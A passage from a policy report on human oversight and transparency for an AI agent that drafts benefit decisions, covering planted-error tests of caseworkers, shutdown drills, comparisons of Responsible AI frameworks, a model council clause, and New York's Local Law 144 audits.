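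This office could accurately report that its software catches 80 per cent of errors and that a human reviews every flag, even though 60 per cent of the errors reach applicants.

| Change | Errors fixed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| The software flags 90% of wrong drafts | 22 or 23 |
| Caseworkers correct 80% of the errors in flagged drafts | 32 |
| Both | 36 |

Better software on its own barely helps, so the city should spend first on whatever lets caseworkers correct more of what they already see, which is probably time. Checking a draft against the original documents might take 15 minutes, so 135 checks would take about 34 hours, or a full working day for five people. Checking all 1,000 drafts this way would take 36 people. If the office assigns two people to the flagged drafts, they have about six minutes for each, which is too little to provide the stated oversight.

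Caseworkers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change one in ten of the 95 sound drafts that the software flagged, they create nine or ten new mistakes, which cancel nearly half of the benefit. Any count of overrides should therefore separate correct overrides from incorrect ones.

The 865 unflagged drafts contain the other 10 errors, an error rate of a little over 1 per cent. Caseworkers will soon learn that these drafts are nearly always fine and stop reading them, so the office still needs to check a random sample. Checking fifty a day would find about three errors a week, and a rise in that number would be the first sign that the software had got worse.

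Applicants can find some errors more easily than anyone in the office. Before the agent drafts a decision, it could show the window cleaner the £1,900 figure and ask whether business costs have already been deducted. People have less reason to report a mistake in their own favour, so the other checks would still be needed.

### Planting errors to test the overseers

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that caseworkers correct half of the errors they are warned about. The city can measure the actual share. Airports already do something similar with security screeners, by projecting false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and recording who notices.

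As in the test of the monitoring software, two experienced staff first agree on the correct outcomes for old claims, and the office then plants known errors in drafts for those claims. It divides caseworkers at random into two groups. One group sees the draft and the documents. The other also sees the information whose value the city wants to test, such as the agent's written reasoning or a highlighted line in the tax return. The office compares the share of planted errors each group corrects and the share of sound drafts each group introduces errors into.

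The groups have to be large enough for the comparison to mean something. Suppose that caseworkers catch 40 per cent of planted errors without the extra information, and the city wants to be able to detect a rise to 60 per cent. With the usual conventions, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement, the number of judgements needed in each group is:

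(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two conventions, and the middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance. The formula assumes that all 94 judgements are independent, as if each came from a different caseworker. But each person will judge several planted errors, and a careful person tends to be careful throughout, so each further judgement from the same person adds less information. The within-person correlation measures how similar one person's judgements are. If it is 0.1 and each caseworker judges 20 planted errors, the office must multiply 94 by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, which is 2.9. It then needs about 273 judgements, or 14 caseworkers, in each group.

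| Planted errors per caseworker | Within-person correlation | Caseworkers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 32 |

Doubling each caseworker's workload in the test only slightly reduces the number of caseworkers needed. The correlation has a larger effect, and the city will not know it in advance, so it should run a small pilot or allow for a higher value. Detecting a smaller improvement takes many more caseworkers, about 56 per group for a rise from 40 to 50 per cent. A small office could have each caseworker work half the time with the information and half without, in random order, to cancel out differences between people. It could also run the test jointly with other cities that use the same agent.

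The planted errors must also be about as rare as real ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people looking for an object in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. If half the drafts in a test are wrong, caseworkers will catch a larger share of the errors than they do in their normal work. About three in ten flagged drafts are wrong, so testing each person on 20 errors takes about 67 drafts, or 17 hours' work at 15 minutes each. The caseworkers should know that the office plants errors from time to time, but not which drafts contain them, and they should work at their normal pace with their normal interruptions.

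The office should not use the results to rank or discipline individuals. If it does, caseworkers will start overriding drafts to be safe, and the test will have created the crumple zone that Elish describes. When both groups miss most of the errors, the city should reduce the caseload or stop using the agent for that type of claim. It can also give the results to the councillors who decide whether to keep the system.

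The office should separately rehearse stopping the agent. The head of the office should order a halt without warning the provider and time how long the agent takes to send its last message. Staff should then count the unfinished claims, check that queued letters have not gone out, and see whether applicants who were in the middle of a chat reached a person. A caseworker should also start one of these drills, since this could reveal obstacles that aren't in the provider's manual, such as having to call three people for permission.

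## Writing transparency into Responsible AI policy

The benefits office could adopt every measure described so far and drop them all within a year, because a new head might decide that the drills and planted errors take too much time. The law requires few of these measures. Responsible AI policy, which consists of the principles, standards and laws meant to keep AI lawful, fair, safe and accountable to people, could make them mandatory, but so far it has produced many more principles than enforceable duties.

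### Dignum's principles and the guidelines of the 2010s

In 2017 the computer scientist Virginia Dignum proposed three principles for AI, known by their initials as ART. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) summarises them. Accountability means explaining and justifying one's decisions and actions to the people concerned. Responsibility is a chain that links what a system does to the decisions of everyone who had a part in it. Transparency means that people can inspect the system's algorithms and data, where the data came from, and how the system changes.

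In Dignum's definitions, accountability and responsibility depend on transparency. The head of the benefits office can't justify a refusal without knowing what the agent did, and nobody can follow a chain of decisions without a record of it. Dignum's chain resembles the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. But none of the three definitions gives anyone the power to correct or stop a system, so people could satisfy all three by thoroughly explaining something they couldn't prevent.

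Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed eight people from three healthcare AI projects in Finland to find out what happens to such principles when nobody formally considers them. One team, which was building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation, made sure it understood its own algorithms in depth because transparency was a formal requirement of the project. The other two teams had no such requirement and used other companies' components without knowing how they worked. A developer on one of these teams said that they had talked about the risks of decision-support systems, "but it doesn't really affect what we do". Eight interviews about prototypes can't show how common this attitude is, but they suggest that a transparency requirement in the specification, which a public buyer can include, achieves more than developers' good intentions.

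Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines, including the 2010 Principles of Robotics, and found eleven recurring principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, but they counted eight different terms under it, among them "explainability", "communication" and "disclosure". The documents also differed on whether to disclose the source code, the use of data, the system's limits, the person responsible or the money invested. Some justified transparency as a way to reduce harm, others as a way to win trust or meet legal requirements, and a few linked it to democracy. Data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

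Neither "control" nor "oversight" is among the terms that Jobin and colleagues list under the eleven principles in their survey. They list "accountability" and "liability" under responsibility, which 60 documents mention, and "reversibility", "redress" and "challenge" under justice. So two organisations could both endorse transparency in 2019 while one meant publishing its code and the other meant reassuring its customers, and neither had to say who could stop an AI system.

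### Six frameworks compared

Later frameworks are more specific. A public buyer is most likely to encounter the six below, which differ greatly in legal force.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. More than forty governments have endorsed them, but they are not legally binding. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. These are not binding either, but the EU's AI Act has since turned much of their content into law, including Article 50's notice requirement and the oversight measures in Article 14. UNESCO's member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The Recommendation calls on governments to act but creates no rights that an applicant could enforce in court.

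The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI that would bind the countries that ratify it. Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. The only ratification was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It then takes effect after a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a Council member, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027.

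The treaty would then cover a city benefits office directly, because it applies in full to public authorities. For private companies, each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations or take other measures. Norway has declared that it will apply them, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act.

The last two frameworks are for organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 as voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the same year, describes a management system for AI, and a company can pay an outside body to certify that it has one. Voluntary documents can still gain legal force through a contract or a statute. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a company use compliance with NIST's guidance as part of its defence.

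| | Notice that it is AI | Explanation | Human oversight | Named responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | People should know when they interact with AI, including at work | Plain information on data, factors and logic, "where feasible and useful"; enough for those harmed to challenge the output | Safeguards for oversight; people can override, repair or retire a harmful system | "AI actors", according to their roles |
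| EU expert group | People have a right to know, and systems should not pose as human | A suitable explanation when a system significantly affects someone's life | People in the loop, monitoring the loop or in overall command | Suggests appointing a person or panel for AI ethics |
| UNESCO recommendation | People should know when AI makes or informs a decision | Reasons for decisions that affect rights and freedoms | People keep ultimate responsibility and never cede life-and-death decisions | Always a person or existing legal entity; a designated member of staff can review decisions |
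| Council of Europe treaty | Notice that one is not dealing with a human, as appropriate to the context | Enough information to contest decisions with a significant effect on human rights | Oversight requirements suited to the context and risk | States must ensure accountability for harm; no post specified |
| NIST framework | No general duty | Staff explain and document the model in its context | Organisations define, assess and document their oversight | Organisations document roles; executives answer for decisions about risk |
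| ISO/IEC 42001 | Listed in the guidance among things to tell users | Documentation for users, with content that the organisation determines | Guidance on when people should oversee and override | The organisation must assign roles |

The frameworks agree most about notice, which is also the easiest duty to meet. The wording on explanation is more cautious, and an organisation could use the phrase "where feasible and useful" to avoid explaining its systems for years. The provisions in the last column are the weakest. The UNESCO recommendation is the firmest there, since it also rejects legal personality for AI systems, as Bryson does. However, none of the six documents identifies whom an injured person should contact.

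An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a product works. The benefits agent's provider could hold a valid certificate while the agent kept mistaking turnover for profit. The city should ask for the certificate's scope and the list of controls the provider chose to leave out, which the standard requires the provider to justify.

### Turning a principle into a duty

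Cranefield and Oren report that scholars of public administration divide holding somebody to account into three phases. First, the person gives information about their conduct. Second, the body entitled to the account questions them about it. Third, that body passes judgement and may impose a sanction. Most AI principles cover only the first phase. A legislator can turn such a principle into a duty by answering six questions.

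| Question | Typical principle | Duty for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Who discloses? | Those who develop or use AI | The head of the Benefits Office |
| What? | Meaningful information | The figures, their sources, the rule and a change that would reverse the outcome |
| To whom? | Stakeholders | Each person whose benefit the office refuses, reduces or stops |
| By when? | In good time | In the decision letter |
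| With what proof? | | Stored copies, which an auditor samples |
| Who sanctions a failure? | | The City Auditor, who can suspend the system |

A New Jersey bill shows that legislators can write precise transparency rules. In October 2026 a state Senate committee approved the FAIR Act, according to National Law Review's *New Regulation on Employer Use of AI-Based Systems in Workplace?* (2026). The bill would cover systems that public bodies use to decide on benefits, but its most detailed provisions are about employers. Employers would have to give workers 10 days' written notice before an adverse decision made with AI took effect. The worker would then have 30 days to see the data and appeal to a designated person who could overturn the decision. Outside auditors' assessments would go into a public registry, and workers could sue. The bill still needs approval from another committee and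 both chambers, and would take effect 18 months after becoming law.

A city council could adopt something shorter for the benefits office:

> (1) Every letter that refuses, reduces or stops a benefit must state whether an AI system drafted, scored, summarised or sorted any part of the claim. (2) If one did, the head of the Benefits Office must include in the letter the figures and facts that decided the claim, the document each came from, the rule applied to them, and the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. The letter must also say how to reach a named member of staff who did not sign it and who has authority to overturn the decision. (3) The time limit for an appeal starts only when the applicant has received this information. (4) The office must keep a copy of the letter, the system's log and a record of the documents the caseworker opened for three years or until any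 appeal has ended, whichever is later. (5) Every quarter the City Auditor must compare 100 such letters, drawn at random, with the claim files and publish the result within 30 days. If more than five letters omit or misstate required information, the office must stop using the system to draft refusals until the Auditor finds that it has corrected the fault. (6) The office must not penalise a caseworker for declining to sign a draft that the caseworker has reported, with reasons, as wrong.

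The third paragraph protects the applicant without anybody having to complain or prove fault. If the office leaves something out, the refusal stays open to appeal. In the earlier case of the wrong deadline, an applicant who had received no proper letter would still have been in time to appeal.

The fifth paragraph uses suspension instead of a fine, because a fine on a city office moves public money from one account to another. If the agent were suspended, the office would lose the speed it bought the agent for. The threshold of five allows for bad luck. An office that gets 2 per cent of its letters wrong would draw six or more bad ones in fewer than 2 per cent of quarters, while an office that gets 10 per cent wrong would exceed the limit in about 94 per cent of quarters. The Auditor must report to the council and not to the head of the office, or the sanction will depend on the person it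 is aimed at.

The sixth paragraph borrows from the New Jersey bill, which would protect certain workers who refuse to follow an AI output they reasonably believe could cause harm. The clause does not mention the provider because the applicant deals with the city. The city can pass on the cost through its contract, for instance by withholding payment during a suspension if the provider caused the fault.

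### Local Law 144 in New York City

New York City's rule on hiring software had most of the elements of a proper duty. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor must be independent, and penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

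The audit compares groups mainly by their impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

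Nobody can know whether the roughly 95 per cent of employers that published nothing were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may use no such tool. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them.

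For this reason, the first paragraph of the benefits clause requires every letter to say whether an AI system took part, so a letter that leaves this out breaches the clause. The definition also depends on what the system did to the claim, not on how much weight the office believes it gave the result.

The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that threshold, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has good reason not to publish, because the maximum penalty for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, whereas a bad ratio on the company's own website could help somebody bring a much larger discrimination claim. That risk grew in one respect in December 2025,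 when New York State expressly recognised claims based on discriminatory effect without intent (National Law Review, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). Local Law 144 itself doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. The city kept no central collection. Some employers or auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved it properly. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave much to the auditor, including whether to examine the software alone or the whole decision process around it.

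The city barely used the information it had. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had looked at 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had also not consulted the city's technology office before deciding whether employers complied.

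Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money, more staff and a research division. The firm is advising companies to list the automated employment tools they use. Better-trained inspectors would catch bad audits, but they would have more trouble with employers that decide the law doesn't cover them, unless the city also narrows employers' discretion to decide that.

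### Public registers of algorithms

Registers, in which public bodies list their systems in one place, are meant to solve the problem that the students could not overcome. Britain and the Netherlands have two of the best-known national registers.

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021. The standard is a form on which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, with a short section for the general public and a longer one for specialists. In February 2024 the government said that departments would have to use it. In November 2024 *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since that announcement, and by January 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee had counted only 33 records.

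About a week after that first report, the newspaper published details of a tool that the Department for Work and Pensions was using to flag possible fraud in claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal assessment had found that the tool flagged people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request, not from the register. The department answered that a human always made the final decision, but Green's research on human oversight gives reason to doubt that reassurance.

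The Dutch register opened in December 2022. It was a response to a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk model that took nationality into account. The register grew faster than the British one and held several hundred entries by the end of 2024, many of them for simple rule-based programs. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of AI use in central government. Government bodies had reported 433 systems, about 5 per cent of which were in the public register. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

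Both registers have a version of the null compliance problem, because a missing entry may mean that a body has no such system, considers it exempt or has not yet registered it. New York City has the same problem with its own agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare their own tools. The March 2026 list contained a record number of tools, but it does not show how many the agencies left out.

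There is little evidence that ordinary residents consult registers, and they have little reason to, because a refused applicant needs the reasons for one refusal rather than a description of the system. Journalists, campaigners, councillors and auditors are more likely readers, but entries often omit what they need, such as error rates by type of claim and the share of decisions reversed on appeal. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen studied the early registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki and warned in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that such lists could encourage "ethics theater", a show of openness that leaves the use of algorithms in welfare unchallenged.

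A city could make its own AI register harder to neglect by barring the treasurer from paying an invoice for any AI system without a current register number. The provider would then press the responsible office to complete the entry. Entries should also expire after a year. The AI Act will require public authorities in the EU to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, so a city could use the same description for both.

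### Seeing a system and being able to govern it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford described this kind of disappointment before New York's council passed its law. In *Seeing without Knowing*, published online in 2016 and in print in 2018, they object to the assumption that looking inside a system produces knowledge of it, and that such knowledge produces accountability. Several of the ten limits of transparency they list closely fit the cases above.

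Ananny and Crawford argue that disclosure can be disconnected from power. If nobody with authority responds to what a company reveals, the company learns that disclosure is safe. Local Law 144 was an extreme case, because an employer could publish a bad audit and lawfully keep using the tool. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it alone. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 web pages in search of a notice. Ananny and Crawford also argue that seeing a system is not the same as understanding it, and that a disclosure is accurate only for the time it was made, because systems change. The benefits agent changes with each new version, and the audits that vanished from employers' websites had been the only public record of older versions of the hiring tools.

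More fundamentally, they argue that an algorithmic system consists of people, institutions and software acting together, so an outsider could read every line of the code and still miss the cause of the harm. They propose looking across the system instead of into it. In the benefits office, that would mean looking at the caseload, the contract and the shared login as well as the agent, which is where most of the faults in this report's example have turned up.

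Defenders of transparency can accept nearly all of this. Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi, whom Vakkuri and colleagues cite, call transparency a "pro-ethical" condition, meaning that it makes ethical conduct possible but does not guarantee it. Bryson and Theodorou likewise wanted openness for the sake of accountability. On this view, Local Law 144 failed because it did not direct disclosures to anyone required to act on them, and the remedy is to do so.

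Defenders of transparency can also point to Rotterdam, which used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud and stopped in 2021 after its own auditors criticised it. In 2023 *Wired* and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and tested it. They found that it gave people higher risk scores for being women, having children or speaking poor Dutch. Studying only the institution that used the model would not have shown how much each of these factors counted. The weaknesses of Local Law 144 are also publicly known only because the law made some employers publish information.

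The remaining disagreement is political. Ananny and Crawford's critique is strongest against disclosure used as a substitute for regulation, and a legislature under pressure often finds it easier to require a report than to forbid a practice. A drafter can check whether a disclosure rule is such a substitute by asking what must happen after someone publishes a bad result. Local Law 144 required nothing at that point, while the benefits clause requires the office to stop using the agent for refusals.

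### Conflicts with privacy

A duty to disclose how a system reached a decision can conflict with other people's privacy. The window cleaner's file may contain a landlord's reply about the rent or a former partner's earnings, and a decision letter that quoted these documents would breach that privacy. The office can usually tell the applicant the figure and the kind of document it came from, and show the document itself only to the reviewer and the appeal judge. If an appeal depends on the former partner's earnings, a judge can decide how much of the evidence each side may see.

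The logs also record what staff do, because the fourth paragraph of the clause requires the office to note which documents a caseworker opened. A manager could easily use that record to measure how quickly people work. That would push caseworkers to sign in a hurry, which is the problem the record is supposed to reveal. The New Jersey bill would forbid employers to punish anyone based solely on keystroke or idle-time tracking. A city could go further by allowing this record to be used only for appeals, audits and tests of the system.

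Being open about fraud checks is harder. Applicants are entitled to know every eligibility rule, since the office wants them to follow the rules. But publishing the patterns that trigger an investigation would help dishonest applicants avoid them. Secrecy also carries a risk, as the British and Dutch cases show, because discrimination can survive longest in the part of the system that outsiders may not inspect. The city can publish the types of information that a fraud check uses and the results by group, while giving the exact criteria only to the Auditor.

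### Conflicts with fairness

The office can't find out whether the agent treats disabled or foreign-born applicants worse without knowing which applicants are disabled or foreign-born. People may least want to give a benefits office this information, and their caution can be justified. *Null Compliance* cites research on hiring in which reassuring statements about diversity led minority applicants to reveal more about themselves, and employers then used what they revealed to discriminate against them. The AI Act permits, under strict conditions, the use of sensitive data to detect bias in high-risk systems. The safest arrangement is to collect the data on a separate form, explain what it is for, and store it where neither the agent nor the caseworkers can see it.

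Many people will still leave the form blank, and the missing answers can reverse the result. Suppose the office approves 50 of 100 claims from men, 42 of 100 from women, and 4 of 40 from people who did not state their sex. If all 40 were men, the approval rate for men would fall from 50% to about 39%, below the 42% for women.

| Assumption about the 40 people | Men approved | Women approved | Women's rate divided by men's |
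|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
| All are women | 50 of 100 | 46 of 140 | 0.66 |
| All are men | 54 of 140 | 42 of 100 | 1.09 |
| The 4 approved are men and the 36 refused are women | 54 of 104 | 42 of 136 | 0.59 |
| The 4 approved are women and the 36 refused are men | 50 of 136 | 46 of 104 | 1.20 |

The published ratio of 0.84 would pass the usual threshold, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.20. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that the hiring tools could often fall below the threshold. Local Law 144 requires audits to report how many people are in an unknown category. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes a nine-item standard for every audit report, because regulators and buyers work from the report and never see the code. It would be enough for the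 city to print the whole table, not just its first row. A wide range would be a reason to collect better data before claiming that the agent is fair.

Even a full year's data can include too few people from a small group to give a reliable impact ratio, because chance has a large effect on small samples. Local Law 144's rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. One in five of the impact ratios in the Cornell study was missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. In a small city, publishing the figures for such a group could also identify its members, since neighbours may know who applied. The office could combine several years' claims before publishing a figure and give the Auditor the yearly numbers in confidence. The Auditor could also read every refused claim from the smallest groups, which takes little time when there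 are only a few and doesn't require a ratio.
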